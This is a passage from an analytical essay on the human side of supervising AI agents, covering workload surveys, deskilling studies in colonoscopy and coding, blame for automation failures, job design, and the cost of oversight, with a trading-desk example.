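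Developers' jobs are now changing in a similar way. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code sessions from February and August (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. They mostly handed over tasks that were dull, self-contained or easy to check, and kept design decisions that depended on knowing the organisation. One respondent estimated that reviewing and revising code now made up at least 70% of the job.

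In the session records, the longest run of actions without human input grew from 9.8 to 21.2 on average, and the number of messages a person sent per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. People gave fewer instructions, and each covered more work. But they still checked much of that work, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Some spent much longer on a task with Claude than without it, usually because they had to clean up its code or understand code they hadn't written.

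The amount of work to check also grew. When Anthropic's engineers adopted Claude Code, the number of finished code changes per engineer rose by 67%. If a colleague took half an hour to review each change, the review time for an engineer who used to finish ten a week would grow from 5 hours a week to more than 8. Some of the extra changes were new work, since survey respondents estimated that nobody would have done 27% of their Claude-assisted tasks without Claude.

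The survey answers are weaker evidence than the session records. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* began by asking for the respondent's name, and people may hesitate to tell their employer that its product doesn't help them. Respondents also had to remember their habits from a year before. They chose from five bands, such as 20–40%, so the 28% average depends on an assumption about where in each band people fell. About half had answered a notice in the company's chat channels, which probably attracted people with strong opinions about Claude.

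### Surveys of workload

Doing less of the work doesn't necessarily make a job less tiring. For *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies on behalf of the Boston Consulting Group, which advises firms on adopting AI. The survey asked whether people had ever had mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond their cognitive capacity, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Of those who used AI, 14% said yes.

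That question can't measure how tiring supervision is, because people could answer yes after a single bad afternoon or after spending too much time with a chatbot. It also names AI as the cause, so the answers don't show whether these people were more tired than they would have been without it.

BCG compared people whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight with people whose jobs involved little. According to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*, the first group put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. However, press accounts differ on what counts as oversight. ITPro describes it as directly overseeing AI agents, while Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, gives reading and interpreting a model's text as an example of high oversight and an agent completing administrative tasks as an example of low oversight.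 If Rogelberg's examples are right, the figures measure the strain of close reading, and someone who lets several agents run might count as having little oversight.

Respondents also rated their productivity higher with two or three AI tools than with one, and lower with four. These ratings don't show how many agents a person can supervise, because one tool may run many agents and another may run none.

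Among people who reported brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the rest. At most about 208 respondents reported it, so sampling error alone makes the nine-point gap uncertain by about seven points either way. People who already want to leave may also be more likely to say that their tools exhaust them.

Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, followed a 200-person American technology firm for eight months. Rogelberg reports that AI increased employees' workloads there and blurred the boundary between work and free time. Following a firm over time is a better way to observe change than a single survey, but the study covered only one firm, and work might have intensified for other reasons.

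Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) has a much larger sample but no comparable figure for fatigue. The research firm Edelman surveyed 20,000 knowledge workers who used AI at work, in ten countries, between February and April 2026. Half chose quality control of AI output as a human skill that becomes more important as AI does more, making it the most common answer. 86% said they treated AI output as a starting point and stayed responsible for the thinking. These are self-reports, and people may misjudge how well they check. In the experiment with hidden coding faults, participants who missed a fault were almost as confident as those who fixed it. The survey also excluded people who don't use AI at work, and Microsoft sells AI tools.

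### What executives expect

Rogelberg cites a survey of 6,000 executives in which 90% had seen no effect of AI on productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. But they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

In *AI could shrink trader roles*, Risk.net quotes a markets executive who wonders whether firms will want to replace ten traders with eight agents, one AI engineer and one risk manager. This is speculation about the near future, and the staffing is optimistic for a firm that needs two people monitoring every algorithm under European rules. The engineer and the risk manager could fill both monitoring roles if the engineer were qualified to act as the trader in charge, but they would have no cover for absences, and monitoring would take up most of the engineer's time.

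Workers' own estimates are also high. Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users how much of their work AI could already do. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that 33% chose 30 to 60% of their tasks, 14% chose 60 to 90%, and about 4% said all of it. The headline's "half of Claude users" includes everyone in the first group, some of whom may have meant only 30%. Someone still has to specify and check the tasks that AI can do, so these answers don't show how much human work would remain.

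### Losing skills and never learning them

Bainbridge warned that operators would lose the skills they needed to take over, and some of the best recent data on this comes from doctors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during a colonoscopy. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without the software, some before its introduction and some after. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones.

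In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) treats this result as a signal that needs further testing, because the study was only a before-and-after comparison. It did not randomize patients, so those who went without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

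| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. But for the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, which would be almost as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have mostly ignored it, in which case using it was unlikely to reduce their skill.

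Timing may explain the rest of the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once people return to working alone. The trading supervisor's situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors. After weeks of watching software hedge the options seller's positions, she might have to do it by hand for an hour. If her skill took several weeks of manual work to return, it would come back too late to help her.

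Beginners may never acquire the skill in the first place. In a randomised trial that Anthropic published in 2026, 52 mostly junior engineers learned Trio, a Python programming library new to all of them, and half could use an AI assistant. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI, covering debugging, reading code, writing code and the concepts behind the library (DevClass, 2026). The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67% (Techzine, *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*), so the AI group gave about a quarter fewer correct answers. It finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference could be due to chance. The AI group was particularly weak at debugging, the skill a supervisor of coding agents needs most.

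InfoQ (2026) also reports that people who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more capable ones may have preferred to ask questions. The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), where people who requested AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. People requested help more often when it was cheaper, so an employer that offers trainees unlimited AI should expect them to use it even when they could learn more by struggling.

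In all of these studies, people used AI as an assistant. The doctors still steered the instrument and looked at every image, and the engineers still had to hand in working code. An agent's supervisor may do none of the work, so she gets less practice than they did and could lose more skill. When she takes over, she must also find out what the agent has already done, which the doctors and engineers did not have to do. The studies therefore give reason for concern about takeovers, but they did not measure how well supervisors handle them.

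Research on autopilots is a closer comparison, since an autopilot flies the aircraft itself. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising failed instruments. If trading is similar, a supervisor who takes over will still know how to place an order but may struggle to decide which orders fit the strategy.

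### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* to describe a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

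In March 2018 a self-driving test car developed by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one and done too little to guard against automation complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The case partly fits Elish's idea, but the operator could have watched the road, so the badly designed job did not remove all of her responsibility.

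Queueing calculations can separate the two in the trading supervisor's case. Suppose the firm requires her to answer every call from a strategy within ten minutes. With the eight strategies in the earlier queue, even a supervisor who never lost concentration would be late for 57% of calls, or about 37 a day. With four strategies, she would be late for 15%. If one of the late calls ended in a large loss, her lateness would not be evidence of negligence. Her managers would need to ask whether an attentive person with the same workload, screen and authority would have prevented the loss.

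The supervisor might still be at fault if she ignored an urgent alert to deal with a minor one, or if she could have paused a strategy while it waited but didn't. Whoever assigned her eight strategies is responsible for the delays that no supervisor could have avoided.

Regulators fined the firms in the two cases of broker failure, at Knight and Citigroup. But a firm that pays a fine can still blame an employee internally. Registering the people who supervise algorithms makes it easier to find a responsible person, but it doesn't give that person more time or authority.

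### Designing the supervisor's job

In the 1970s the organisational psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham proposed that five features make a job motivating: it uses a variety of skills, produces a whole and identifiable result, matters to other people, gives the worker autonomy and provides feedback on how well the work is going. Workers rate each from 1 to 7, and a formula combines the ratings:

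motivating potential = (variety + wholeness + importance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Suppose a trader who works by hand gives 5 to each of the first three features, and 6 to autonomy and feedback. Her job scores 180. If she moves to supervising and her ratings for autonomy and feedback fall to 4 and 2, the new job scores 40. Later research found that adding the ratings predicts satisfaction about as well as multiplying them, so the exact scores matter little. The features predict satisfaction better than they predict performance, so a satisfied supervisor may still miss errors.

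The lack of feedback is probably the hardest part to fix. A trader knows by evening what price she paid, but a supervisor who pauses a strategy never sees what it would have earned. The firm could keep running the strategy in a simulated account and show the supervisor the result, while warning her that one result proves little. Feedback helped participants in the coding experiment fix more silent defects, which is some evidence that it helps people supervise agents.

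The queueing model and the drone experiments support limiting how many agents one person supervises, but they don't give a number for a trading desk. Hackman and Oldham's job features suggest another reason for a limit, since a supervisor can follow four related strategies from mandate to result but would see only the alerts from twenty. With too few agents, though, she may have little to do and stop paying attention.

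*Breaks and shifts.* Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and shared shifts as well as rotation, but have not tested these measures on people who supervise agents. British air traffic controllers normally take a half-hour break after two hours at their screens. A trading firm that copied this would need five supervisors to keep four positions staffed.

Shifts also create *handovers*, when the outgoing supervisor should tell the next one which strategies she paused and why, which limits she changed temporarily, and what clients told her. A 2014 study found that medical errors fell by 23% after nine North American hospitals trained junior doctors in a standard handover, although the study had no separate control group. Few firms seem to have a standard handover for supervising agents. Even among the most advanced AI users in Microsoft's survey, only 26% said their team had documented,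 repeatable procedures for agent workflows, handovers to people and quality standards.

*Authority to stop without penalty.* A supervisor who fears blame will wait too long. If she thinks only about her own position, she stops an agent when

p > penalty for a needless stop / (penalty for a needless stop + penalty for a missed failure)

If her manager would be equally angry about a needless stop and a missed failure, she stops the agent only once p, the probability that it has failed, passes 50%. In the duplicate-orders example, the firm wanted her to stop at about 1%, so it should impose no penalty for a needless stop when she suspects a malfunction. For poor results, the firm's threshold was 55%. A supervisor who faced no penalty for needless stops might pause a sound strategy after every bad week, so the firm's written rules should decide those cases. The argument for this arrangement relies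 on reasoning about incentives, because none of the experiments described earlier penalised people for stopping an agent.

Mitchell and colleagues add that a reviewer should not profit from the output she approves, and that firms should drop targets that reward her for volume. They also suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, but warn that an employer could use these records against the reviewer. A firm that wants accurate data on fatigue should keep it out of performance reviews.

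The pilots' results suggest that drills should concentrate on diagnosis. For example, a trading supervisor could get a strategy's positions in the middle of a simulated crash and have ten minutes to decide what to hedge. Regular manual work might also keep skills fresher. Some of Anthropic's engineers deliberately solve problems without Claude, and in Microsoft's survey, 43% of the most advanced AI users said they did some work without AI to keep their skills sharp, compared with 30% of the others. None of these people were tested to see whether the practice worked.

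Manual practice on real cases can also mean worse results for patients and clients. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. At that rate, if doctors did one procedure in ten without AI to stay in practice, they would miss every adenoma in about 14 extra patients per 1,000. A trading supervisor can practise in a simulated account without costing a client anything.

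*Entry-level training.* The randomised coding trial is the strongest evidence for any of these choices, though it measured learning over a single session. It supports having beginners write their first programs by hand, or at least making sure they can explain and debug code before they supervise an agent that writes it. Firms also need to test trainees without AI, because two trainees can submit equally good work with it and differ greatly in what they have learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site that cannot stop people from using AI. The paper associates a certain pattern in users' practice records with AI use. Among users with no link to elite contests, those who showed this pattern more strongly improved more slowly, but elite contestants who showed it did not.

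Informal teaching may also decline. A senior engineer at Anthropic regretted getting fewer questions from junior colleagues, but accepted that Claude gave them better answers and that they learned faster. Senior colleagues also learn from those questions what a beginner misunderstands, which helps them decide when that person is ready to supervise.

### What the supervision costs

The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* reports that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of an AI agent for banking customer service. Tokens, the pieces of text that AI companies charge for, made up 20 to 25%. The article is an opinion piece by an executive at MongoDB, a database company, who attributes the figures to McKinsey without naming a report, date or method. It is therefore unclear whether McKinsey measured the costs at a real bank or modelled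 them, and whether oversight includes serving the customers whom the agent passes to a person.

Even if the estimate is accurate, a high share of the running cost doesn't mean that oversight is expensive. Suppose each conversation costs €1 to run, including 72.5 cents for oversight and 22.5 cents for tokens. At €40 an hour, 72.5 cents pays for about 65 seconds of a person's time. An employee who handled the whole conversation in six minutes would cost €4. If token prices then halved, oversight's share would rise to about 82%, even though the amount of oversight stayed the same.

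A firm deciding how many supervisors to hire should compare the cost of another supervisor with the losses that person would prevent. If the trading supervisor costs the firm €300,000 a year, supervising each of her eight strategies costs €37,500. Hiring a second supervisor, so that each handles four strategies, would double the cost per strategy to €75,000 and cut the average wait from 24 minutes to 4. Each strategy makes about 2,000 calls a year, so it would wait 40,000 fewer minutes. The second supervisor is worth hiring if a minute of waiting costs more than about 94 cents on average. Most minutes probably cost nothing, but in the earlier example of a falling index, the trend-follower lost €2,500 a minute. Preventing 15 minutes of such losses per strategy each year would cover the extra salary.
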